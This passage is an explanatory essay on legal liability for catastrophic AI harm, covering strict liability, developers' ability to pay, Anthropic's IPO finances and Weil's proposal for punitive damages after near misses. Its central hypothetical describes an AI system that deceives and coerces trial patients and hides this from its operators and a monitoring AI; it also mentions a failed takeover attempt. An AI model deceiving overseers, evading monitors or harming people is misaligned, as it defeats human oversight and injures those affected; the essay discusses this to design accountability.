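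The hope of a government rescue also weakens incentives. If a developer with a W of $250 billion thinks there is an even chance that the government would pay its victims and leave its owners unharmed, its expected loss in a disaster falls to $125 billion. It would then stop buying the safeguard under strict liability. The rescue has this effect only if it protects the owners. Shareholders who expect to lose the company when the government compensates the victims still have a reason to avoid the disaster.

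### Should developers pay for all the harm if they get only part of the benefit?

The examples so far assume that an AI system benefits only its developer. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule partly because AI also helps people who never pay the developer.

Suppose the system that earns its developer $500 million a year also brings other people benefits worth $2 billion. Running it with the safeguard costs society $1.2 billion, for a net gain of $1.3 billion. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would shut the system down, because its costs would be $1.2 billion and its income only $500 million.

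Under strict liability, a developer with a W of $150 billion would run the system without the safeguard. Society would get $2.5 billion in benefits and bear $2 billion in expected harm, a net gain of $500 million. That is worse than running it with the safeguard, but better than shutting it down.

Weil replies that governments should pay for the benefits directly instead of excusing the risks. Grants, tax credits and prizes can go to the kinds of AI development that help outsiders most, and Congress has already set aside billions of dollars for such subsidies. Letting developers impose risks on other people is also a subsidy, but it is poorly targeted because the most dangerous projects receive the most. He adds that if developers can make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, liability will mostly encourage them to do that.

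In the example, Weil's solution works if the subsidy is large enough. With a public subsidy of $1 billion a year, even a developer that paid for all the harm would run the system and buy the safeguard. Full liability without the subsidy produces the worst of these outcomes, so a government that adopted only the liability half of Weil's policy could do more harm than good.

A negligence rule works well here without a subsidy. The developer with $150 billion buys the safeguard, owes nothing further, and keeps the system running. This supports Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence where outside benefits are large and courts know which precautions to demand. The outside benefits are the same with or without the safeguard, so they are no reason to excuse developers from cheap precautions.

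### Do firms really behave this way?

The most direct evidence comes from pollution by subsidiaries. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court strengthened some parent companies' protection from the cost of cleaning up after their subsidiaries. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) compares subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with those whose parents did not. The added protection increased toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control rather than higher production.

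This is fairly good evidence for the model's prediction that owners with less to lose permit more harm, because the change came from a court and not from the companies. But ordinary pollution is frequent and easy to measure, so we can't use the result to estimate how much a developer would neglect a disaster that might happen once in 500 years.

Firms can also arrange to leave victims less to collect. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company can leave the hazardous part of its production to a small one, which may have few assets or no longer exist when the victims sue. In related work, Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb,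 in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that where companies faced lawsuits over workers' exposure to hazardous materials, they tended to do fewer stages of production themselves, and small firms produced more.

The growth of small firms is weak evidence that companies were trying to avoid paying damages. Higher liability changes costs and prices throughout an industry, which can make room for new firms even if they could all pay their victims. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states that adopted strict liability for hazardous waste at different times. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown in response to the law.

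The same comparison suggests that liability works on firms with enough to lose. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases, but this result appeared only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced the states' choice of law.

### Is more prevention worth what it costs?

A firm that spends less than its potential victims would like isn't necessarily spending too little. The $200 million safeguard is worthwhile because the example assumes it prevents $1 billion of harm. Whether similarly worthwhile safeguards exist for AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much they reduce the danger.

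Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate how much the whole country should spend. He starts from the value that American agencies place on preventing one death, roughly $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual American output per person.

In his model, a single danger of human extinction arrives after ten years. In the main version, the probability of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything on prevention, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The calculation includes no value for future generations. The optimal policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

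Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but it was zero in 33%, generally because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raised the average to 18.4%.

These recommendations look far too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. He puts yearly output at about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. But reducing the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Jones measures income by the decade but appears to value a life using a figure meant for single years. In the main version of the model, even the first dollar of spending would prevent only about 40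 cents of harm.

The simulations are therefore poor evidence that the country should spend several percent of its output on AI safety. Jones's basic reasoning about the value of life is unaffected, and more effective precautions could still be worth a great deal. But he has only a wide range of assumptions about how effective precautions are, and no measurements. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

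Shulman and Thornley also leave future generations out of their main argument. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, and take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. The probabilities over a century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the danger is constant. Since some people might survive a catastrophe, each American's chance of dying in one is about 1% over the next decade.

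More than half of that risk comes from the estimate for AI, which Shulman and Thornley call the most speculative. Lowering that estimate from 10% to 1% would roughly halve an American's risk, to about 0.5% per decade, which would still justify some precautions. Shulman and Thornley argue that many measures available to governments pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, including better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics.

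A particular precaution is easier to justify than spending a fixed share of national output. At $10 million per life, a $200 million safeguard is worth its cost if it saves an average of 20 lives a year. In a country of 340 million people, that means reducing each person's yearly chance of dying by about 1 in 17 million. Even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could be enough, but someone still has to show that the safeguard works.

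## How much could today's AI developers pay?

In the earlier example, a developer under strict liability bought the $200 million safeguard only if W, the amount that could be collected from it, was above $200 billion. For a real developer, insurance is the smallest part of W.

### How much insurance do they have?

In October 2025, unnamed sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) says the figure is disputed, so $300 million is best treated as an upper estimate. Anthropic had recently agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, five times as much, over its alleged use of pirated books to train its models, with some of the money to come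 from its own funds.

OpenAI also considered setting aside investors' money for future claims, possibly in a captive insurer. Moving cash from a parent company to its captive doesn't make the group any richer, but it might help victims, because the parent's other creditors could find that cash harder to reach.

Cover was still in short supply a year later. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re's $50 million policy would meet 0.25% of a $20 billion claim.

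Lewin-Smith sells AI insurance, so he may benefit from talk of a shortage, but the brokers Marsh and Aon also describe one. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said in 2025 that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused losses for many customers at once. AI developers seem to be far below Trout's $20 billion maximum.

Developers also have ordinary liability and cyber policies, many of which don't mention AI. According to Aon, such policies cover more than 90% of insured AI risk. Insurers have begun to remove this coverage. Verisk's optional AI exclusions became available in January 2026, and by mid-year insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

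That count exaggerates how much cover customers have lost so far. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer use it but doesn't add it to any policy. American International Group, for example, adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited and expects older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, to cause policyholders more trouble for now. Verisk is also considering an exclusion for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which could matter more for catastrophic accidents.

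Policies written specifically for AI also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, which suits a hospital using one diagnostic tool better than a developer whose models have many uses. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could include any large language model.

These gaps hardly affect W for the richest developers. If Anthropic had the $300 million of insurance cover reported for OpenAI, that cover would add about 0.1% to the money Anthropic now holds.

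### What has Anthropic disclosed?

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its registration statement, which a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. It contains unusually detailed accounts for an AI developer, and investors could sue Anthropic if those accounts were misleading.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the same filing, the company questioned whether insurers could cover such a disaster and warned of "potentially significant uninsured losses", according to the National Law Review.

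Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including employees' share options and similar promises, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the sale also gave Anthropic far more cash.

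| Anthropic's money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026 | $131.8 billion |
| Its own proceeds from the public offering | about $79.4 billion |
| Private sale of shares to chip and cloud companies | $26 billion |
| Total | about $237 billion |

The total leaves out Anthropic's earnings and spending since September. The net effect was probably small by comparison, since its third-quarter operating loss was $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. The table also omits bank credit lines. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* gives a September figure of $146.6 billion that includes them, but banks might refuse to lend to a company that had just caused a catastrophe.

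Anthropic has this much cash despite reporting a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* explains that much of the loss was an accounting entry. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that investors could convert into shares. When the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had about $131.7 billion.

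Anthropic's future bills are a bigger worry for victims. The company has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases through 2045, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It could avoid some of this spending. In September, when the total was at least $518 billion, Reuters examined a confidential version of the filing and found that Anthropic had to pay about 80% of that total even if it didn't use the computers. Up to $84.5 billion was for computing from Elon Musk's xAI, and Anthropic could cancel most of that with 90 days' notice, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

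### Why does market value overstate what victims could collect?

A company worth $1.1 trillion may still be unable to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Anthropic's $237 billion is only about a fifth of that value. Most of the rest reflects profits that investors expect later, and a catastrophe could prevent the company from earning them.

Suppose a disaster cut the value of Anthropic's expected profits from about $860 billion to $300 billion, and a court ordered the company to pay $800 billion in damages. Including its cash, the company would be worth about $540 billion before paying the damages. It couldn't raise the remaining $260 billion or so by selling new shares, because buyers would know their money would go straight to the victims.

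The victims could instead receive the company's shares through bankruptcy, as PG&E's victims did in part, and wait for the $300 billion of profits. W therefore includes both the cash and whatever the business is still worth after the disaster.

Anthropic's customers could leave much faster than PG&E's. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that many large clients have no long-term contract. A government might also order Anthropic to switch off the model that caused the harm.

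Another developer's accident could also hurt Anthropic. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned investors that a serious incident involving any advanced AI might cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation. That could also lower the value of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, each worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. If a Google model caused the catastrophe, Google might have to sell its stake to pay damages when few investors wanted to own an AI company.

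Share prices can fall a long way without a disaster. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and traded at around $99 later that day, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Counting employees' options, the company lost more than $200 billion in value, almost as much as all its cash. The financial firm Truist studied 32 of the largest share offerings ever and found that more than half the companies lost at least 50% of their value at some point in their first year of trading, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

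### Who else would claim the money?

Much of the hardware Anthropic uses belongs to other companies. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the new company could take the chips back, and victims could not sell them to collect damages. Broadcom has promised to cover part of any shortfall, up to about $43 billion, and would probably try to recover that money from Anthropic.

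Lenders with security over Anthropic's property would also be paid before the victims. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he would like to use debt at some point. Borrowing brings in cash at first, but victims gain little if Anthropic spends it on data centres and pledges them to the lenders.

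The suppliers' claims could be even larger. American bankruptcy law lets a company abandon contracts it no longer wants. The supplier can then claim for its loss as an ordinary creditor, usually with the same priority as an accident victim. In September, Anthropic's obligations to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, together with its Broadcom-related leases, came to about $414 billion. The suppliers could reduce their losses by renting some of the computing capacity to other customers, unless the catastrophe had also destroyed demand for AI.

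The following table shows how much this matters. It assumes that the disaster leaves Anthropic's business worthless, that its $237 billion of cash is intact, and that no lender has security over the cash. The $200 billion for suppliers' claims is a guess at what Anthropic would still owe them after they found other customers.

| Award to victims | Suppliers' claims | Victims receive | Share of the award |
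|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
| $200 billion | none | $200 billion | 100% |
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $119 billion | 59% |
| $1 trillion | none | $237 billion | 24% |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $198 billion | 20% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic could pay a $200 billion award in full only if its other creditors claimed less than $37 billion.

Suppliers' claims weaken deterrence as well. If the business collapsed and Anthropic owed its suppliers $200 billion, shareholders would have only $37 billion left for a court to take, far below the $200 billion threshold in the safeguard example. The risk of losing the business would still encourage care, even without a lawsuit.

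Delay could leave even less for victims, who might spend years in court while Anthropic kept getting bills. If its revenue stopped, paying suppliers the $69.8 billion due within 12 months would use up nearly 30% of its cash. These bills will grow as suppliers deliver more computers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates that the five largest deals will eventually cost an average of $103 billion a year. A bankruptcy filing would freeze most of these payments, so victims might receive more if the company filed early.

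### Which developers could pay?

In 2025, Trout tested whether each leading developer could pay a $20 billion liability, his maximum for insurance. He found that the largest technology companies could, but the start-ups could not.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $20.28 billion of cash and short-term investments, so a $20 billion award would have taken almost all of it. After its share offering, it has nearly twelve times as much, and could pay $20 billion from cash and keep operating, provided its customers stayed.

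OpenAI is harder to assess than Anthropic because it filed for its share offering confidentially, and the public can't yet examine its accounts. It had raised about $60 billion from investors by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, but that doesn't show how much was left. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) report in *Anthropic confidentially files to go public* that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. At that valuation, it could probably raise $20 billion after an accident that left its business mostly intact. Raising $200 billion would be much harder, because investors would have to put in nearly a quarter of the company's March valuation just after it had caused a disaster.

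SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its June offering at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. Its launch and satellite customers might stay after an AI disaster, and their business could help pay a large award. But much of its valuation depends on future growth, and the offering raised well below $200 billion.

Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are in a stronger position because they already make large profits from other products. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, and Microsoft earned about the same in the year to June 2025. A $20 billion award would cost either company about ten weeks' profit. A $200 billion award would cost about two years' profit, but either could probably borrow that much if its main businesses survived. Meta earned about $62 billion in 2024, so a $200 billion award would cost it more than three years' profit.

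Alphabet or Microsoft might be able to pay a trillion-dollar award. A business that reliably earned $100 billion a year would be worth about $1.25 trillion to investors who wanted an 8% return, even if it never grew. It could pay $1 trillion by giving victims four-fifths of the company. But if the disaster halved its profits, the business would be worth only $625 billion and could not pay in full. A disaster of that size would probably hurt the advertisers and office workers whose spending produces Alphabet's and Microsoft's profits.

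| Developer | $20 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet or Microsoft | Yes | Probably | Only if most of its other profits survived |
| Meta | Yes | Uncertain | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic | Yes | Doubtful if its business collapsed | Very unlikely |
| SpaceX | Probably | Uncertain | Very unlikely |
| OpenAI | Probably | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
| A start-up with $1 billion | No | No | No |

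The first column is fairly reliable, at least for companies with published accounts. The $200 billion column depends mostly on whether customers and investors would stay after the disaster, and no AI developer has caused one large enough to test that. The answers can also change quickly. Anthropic's W grew more than tenfold in eleven months, and it could shrink almost as fast if revenue fell short of its computing bills.

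Anthropic's richest shareholders would probably not make up a shortfall. Because of limited liability, Amazon and Google could lose their whole investment in the company without owing its victims anything, unless a court found that they had helped cause the harm.

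## Can courts charge for uninsurable risk in smaller cases?

If a court can collect at most $50 billion from a developer, it can collect $2 billion in damages but not $1 trillion. Weil therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a small accident in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer should pay for the harm done, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. Weil calls such an accident a near miss, or a "warning shot".

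Weil gives the example of a company that puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. Few people volunteer, so the system deceives or coerces patients into taking part. It hides this from the people running the trial and from a second AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes 100 patients ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million, which the company can pay.

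The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add that amount as punitive damages, giving each patient $20 million on top of the $100,000.

The company presumably trusted the system, since it deployed it. But it couldn't have been confident that a system that would deceive its supervisors would stop at one drug trial. The punitive damages charge the company for taking that risk, even though things turned out fairly well.

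The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell had already proposed punitive damages for wrongdoers who often escape liability. They argued that if victims trace a pollutant to its source only one time in four, the polluter should pay four times the harm each time they do. In his AXRP interview, Weil describes this as the most convincing reason for having punitive damages. He applies the same reasoning to a developer that escapes paying because the damages would be too large to collect.

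### How would a jury calculate the award?

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

| Term | Meaning | In the drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Punitive damages for this plaintiff | $20 million |
| *N* | Expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate | $2 billion |
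| *CP* | This plaintiff's compensatory damages | $100,000 |
| *CT* | Total expected harm that the defendant could compensate | $10 million |
| *EP* | How strongly preventing this plaintiff's injury would reduce the uninsurable risk | Same as *EA* |
| *EA* | The average of that figure across all the compensable harms | Same as *EP* |

The last two terms are elasticities, which measure how closely two risks move together. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

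The elasticity ratio is meant to stop a company from preventing only small accidents while ignoring the larger danger. Suppose the drug-trial system might also injure patients by miscalculating their doses. Fixing its arithmetic would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so those injuries have an elasticity of 0.2, compared with 1 for injuries from deception. If the two accidents are equally likely and equally harmful, the average elasticity is 0.6. The company would then pay about $3.3 billion in punitive damages for a deception case and about $670 million for an arithmetic case.

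Without the ratio, either case would cost $2 billion, so the company could halve its expected punitive damages just by fixing the arithmetic. With the ratio, the same repair would cut them by only a sixth, provided juries kept using the old average of 0.6. If juries recalculated the average after the repair, it would rise to 1, the award in a deception case would fall to $2 billion, and the company would again save half.

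N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, could examine specific ways a system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it, then the chance that it would act if it could. For example, if there is a 20% chance that a system could disable the power grid and a 1% chance that it would do so if able, the combined chance is 0.2%, the same as in the drug-trial case. The total expected harm from all the ways they studied would be a minimum for N, since the evaluators would probably miss some.

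N depends on what the company knew, or should have known, when it trained or deployed the system. The later accident shouldn't change the evaluators' probabilities, although it can suggest which dangers they ought to examine. In the interview, Weil allows jurors a little more freedom, because the way a system failed may reveal what its developer should have noticed beforehand. But jurors who have heard for weeks how a system deceived 100 patients could easily go further and conclude that the danger had been obvious.

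### How large would the award have to be?

A risky system might never have a near miss. Suppose the drug-trial system had a 1% chance of producing one. If juries award $2 billion in punitive damages whenever that happens, the company expects to pay $20 million, a hundredth of the harm it is supposed to take into account.

If *q* is the probability of a near miss, the award must be *N*/*q* for the company's expected payment to equal *N*. If *N* is $2 billion and *q* is 1%, the award must be $200 billion.

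Weil's formula can produce either figure, depending on how a jury measures CT. He defines CT as the harm the conduct was expected to cause. By that definition, CT is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, and each of the 100 patients would receive $2 billion in punitive damages. But he later says that estimating CT mostly means adding up the harm the system has actually done. That harm is $10 million, which gives the $2 billion total in his example. The two methods agree only if the accident was practically certain from the start.

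Only the version based on expected harm makes the company expect to pay the full $2 billion. It also addresses the arithmetic repair, because eliminating one kind of accident raises the awards for the others enough to keep the expected total the same.

The drawback is that the award may itself be too large to collect. The table below assumes that N is $2 billion and that victims could collect at most $50 billion from the company after a near miss.

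| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Company expects to pay | Company expects to pay if the award is always $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $200 billion | $500 million | $20 million |
| 0.1% | $2 trillion | $50 million | $2 million |

The company expects to pay the full $2 billion only if the chance of a near miss is at least N divided by W, which is 4% here.

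The $200 million safeguard from the earlier example would cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, halving N. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the safeguard reduces the award from $20 billion to $10 billion. That saves the company an average of $1 billion, so it buys the safeguard. If the chance is 1%, the award falls from $200 billion to $100 billion, but the company could pay only $50 billion of either. The safeguard would save it nothing in punitive damages unless it also made near misses less likely. If it halved their probability, the company would save an average of $250 million and would buy the safeguard.

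A W of $50 billion is probably too low for a near miss, because an accident that injured 100 patients would leave most of the business intact. The developer could pay part of the award from its cash and raise more from investors who still expected profits. Courts that charge the developer after a near miss can therefore collect wealth that a catastrophe would destroy.

Insurers would pay less, because some American states bar them from paying punitive damages. That should strengthen deterrence, since the company would have to use its own money.

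Developers of very dangerous systems would still avoid the full charge. In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of a failed takeover attempt that had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, N alone would be $500 billion, so the award might be uncollectible even if a near miss were certain. He expects the method to work better for risks of 1 in 100 or less.

### Would American law allow it?

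American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of tort law, requires "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove either against an AI developer, and would allow punitive damages for ordinary negligence and under strict liability. State courts could make that change, but he told AXRP he didn't expect them to.

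Ramakrishnan makes recklessness sound easier to prove. If a developer releases a model knowing it is quite likely to behave dangerously, that knowledge may justify punitive damages under existing law. Arguing that it couldn't have reduced the danger would strengthen the case for them. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had used that defence against a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

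Even a plaintiff who proved recklessness would face a limit on punitive damages, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process restricts them. Four of the Court's decisions are directly relevant to near misses.

*TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993) supports Weil most strongly. TXO, an oil and gas company, brought a groundless claim to avoid paying royalties to another company, which spent $19,000 defeating it. A jury awarded that sum and $10 million in punitive damages, more than 500 times as much, and the Supreme Court upheld the award. Justice Stevens's opinion, which only three of the nine justices joined in full, took into account the millions in royalties that the other company would have lost if the scheme had worked. It also quoted a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires into a crowd and, by luck, only breaks a $10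 pair of glasses. The West Virginia court thought a jury could reasonably make him pay thousands of dollars.

A majority of the Supreme Court accepted in *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996) that potential harm could count when courts review punitive damages. BMW had sold a repainted car as new, and an Alabama jury put the buyer's loss at $4,000. The Court threw out a punitive award of $2 million and told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law set for similar conduct. Unlike the man firing into the crowd, BMW hadn't threatened the buyer with anything worse than he suffered.

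In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court set a rough ceiling on punitive damages. It overturned a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. It allowed for exceptions, including especially bad conduct that caused only a small economic loss. The Utah court had defended the award partly by estimating that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. That is close to Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, but the Supreme Court thought the estimate had little to do with the harm to the Campbells.

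In the drug trial, punitive damages are $2 billion, or 200 times the compensation. If a court allowed only nine times the compensation, the company would pay $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the $2 billion.

The biggest obstacle is *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a lawsuit by a smoker's widow. The Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. It explained that the potential harm considered in its earlier decisions was "harm potentially caused the plaintiff". A jury may still consider the danger to the public when it decides how blameworthy the conduct was.

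Almost all of Weil's $2 billion is for potential harm to strangers. If Americans shared a $1 trillion loss equally, each patient's share would be about $2,900, or $6 after multiplying by the 0.2% chance of the loss. Weil could argue that the jury would be punishing the company only for taking a risk, since no stranger was harmed. But he calculates the award from what those strangers stood to lose, which is hard to reconcile with *Williams*.

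The comparison would change if the catastrophe could have killed everyone, including the patients. At $10 million per life, an award of $20 million is only twice what each patient could have lost. A court might accept that ratio if it ignored how unlikely the catastrophe was. *TXO* gives some support for doing so, since the opinion counted what the victim would have lost if the scheme had succeeded. But TXO intended its scheme to succeed, and a court would probably treat an accidental 0.2% risk differently. Weil also notes that the American rule excluding the victim's own loss from death damages, taken literally, would make the damages for a quick and painless extinction zero, since no relatives would survive to claim for their own losses.

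Weil places more hope in legislation. A state could abolish the recklessness requirement by statute, which would give developers notice of the punitive damages before they took the risk. Weil thinks this could satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. A statute that also set a civil penalty for near misses would help with *Gore*'s comparison between punitive damages and civil penalties. But *Williams* was also about a defendant's chance to answer claims made on behalf of people who aren't in court, and advance notice doesn't provide that.

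The politics are difficult too. Weil admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and the state legislators he has spoken to worry about opposing the technology industry. He expects more support if legislators are already considering a ban or pause on advanced AI, because making developers pay for the risks they create would seem moderate by comparison.

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) instead proposes a model bill that would make developers strictly liable only after a disaster that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The largest developers could pay for some disasters of that size, so the bill could improve their incentives. But a case in which 100 patients survived with $10 million of injuries would fall below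 the threshold, and the bill's main provisions include no charge for a catastrophe that nearly happened.

### Can juries price a catastrophe that didn't happen?

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) raises the due process problem and several practical ones. He expects accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger to be hard to identify. Courts would estimate the danger case by case, without all the available information, so their awards would vary widely. He would rather have the government charge developers for the risk in advance.

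Weil answers concerns about juries by arguing that their mistakes don't matter much if they are as likely to award too much as too little. A developer deciding whether to buy a safeguard cares about the average award. This argument holds only if the developer can pay whatever the jury awards. Suppose the right award is $200 billion and the developer has exactly that much, but juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $380 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer expects to pay only $110 billion, because it can't pay the last $180 billion of the larger award.

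Trout also suspects that developers would get more from good lawyers than from safety research. Lawyers who could reduce a $200 billion award by a tenth after a near miss would save the company $20 billion, and it could wait until after the accident to hire them. But if lawyers always removed a tenth of the award, safety spending would still save nine-tenths of what it saved before. Lawyers would weaken the incentive to invest in safety much more if they could usually defeat the claim, and they have a reasonable chance of that because the legal theory is untested.

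The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a simpler rule that would give juries less freedom. He listed ways an AI system might become dangerous. Under his rule, punitive damages would rise by a set formula with the number of items on the list that applied to the accident. Weil objects that many of the items, such as whether a system is improving itself, are matters of degree, and that they don't all deserve equal weight. Weil would still accept a fixed formula in a statute if somebody found a good one.

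van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that liability can do the main work of controlling AI risk. Besides the judgment-proof problem, they point out that judges sometimes limit "enormous" liability because it seems unfair. Jurors may also lack the technical knowledge to judge a developer's precautions. They therefore want regulation to do most of the work, with liability in support.

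Weil agrees that existing law fails to deter the largest harms, and he proposes punitive damages to fix this. He replies that regulators must also estimate the danger, and do so before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can study a particular failure with help from both sides' experts. Regulators also need to know which precautions to require, whereas a developer facing liability can look for better ones itself.

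This reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator often needs only a much rougher estimate. The $200 million safeguard halves N, so it is worth requiring whenever N is above $400 million. The regulator doesn't need to know whether N is $1 billion or $10 billion, but a jury would have to choose between awards that differ tenfold.

Lawsuits may also be too slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a case can take years to reach judgment and most valid claims settle before then, which leaves few rulings to guide developers. Weil says a statute could set the rules in advance, and that developers would respond to the expected cost of losing even before any court had made an award. Settlements can also deter, provided the company pays roughly what it would expect to pay at trial.

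In his original paper, Weil considers sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, so that someone with a $100,000 injury would not receive $20 million. But this could let companies settle for too little. Suppose the fund takes three-quarters of the punitive damages. A patient who was sure to win would keep about $5.1 million after a trial, so both the patient and the company would gain from a $6 million settlement that left the fund with nothing. The company would pay less than a third of the intended amount. Legislators could prevent this by giving the fund a share of settlements too, though the parties might then describe the money as compensation to avoid sharing it.

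Ramakrishnan is more concerned that companies would avoid learning about dangers. A developer that tests for a danger creates records that plaintiffs can use to show it knew about the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Weil's version counts what the company should have known, so deliberate ignorance wouldn't be a complete defence. But if a company never ran a test, a jury would have to guess what the test would have found, and the company might benefit from the uncertainty. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to make sure developers investigate.

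Van der Merwe and colleagues support clearer legislation on damages that go beyond compensation for especially risky or reckless behaviour. They don't endorse charging a developer for a catastrophe that never happened, but a punitive award for recklessness in a near miss would fit both views.

### What if there is no near miss?

Without a near miss, courts have no smaller case in which to charge the developer. Weil's method therefore requires that, for each dangerous system, a near miss is likely to come before the catastrophe. He acknowledges that it wouldn't work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give such warnings.

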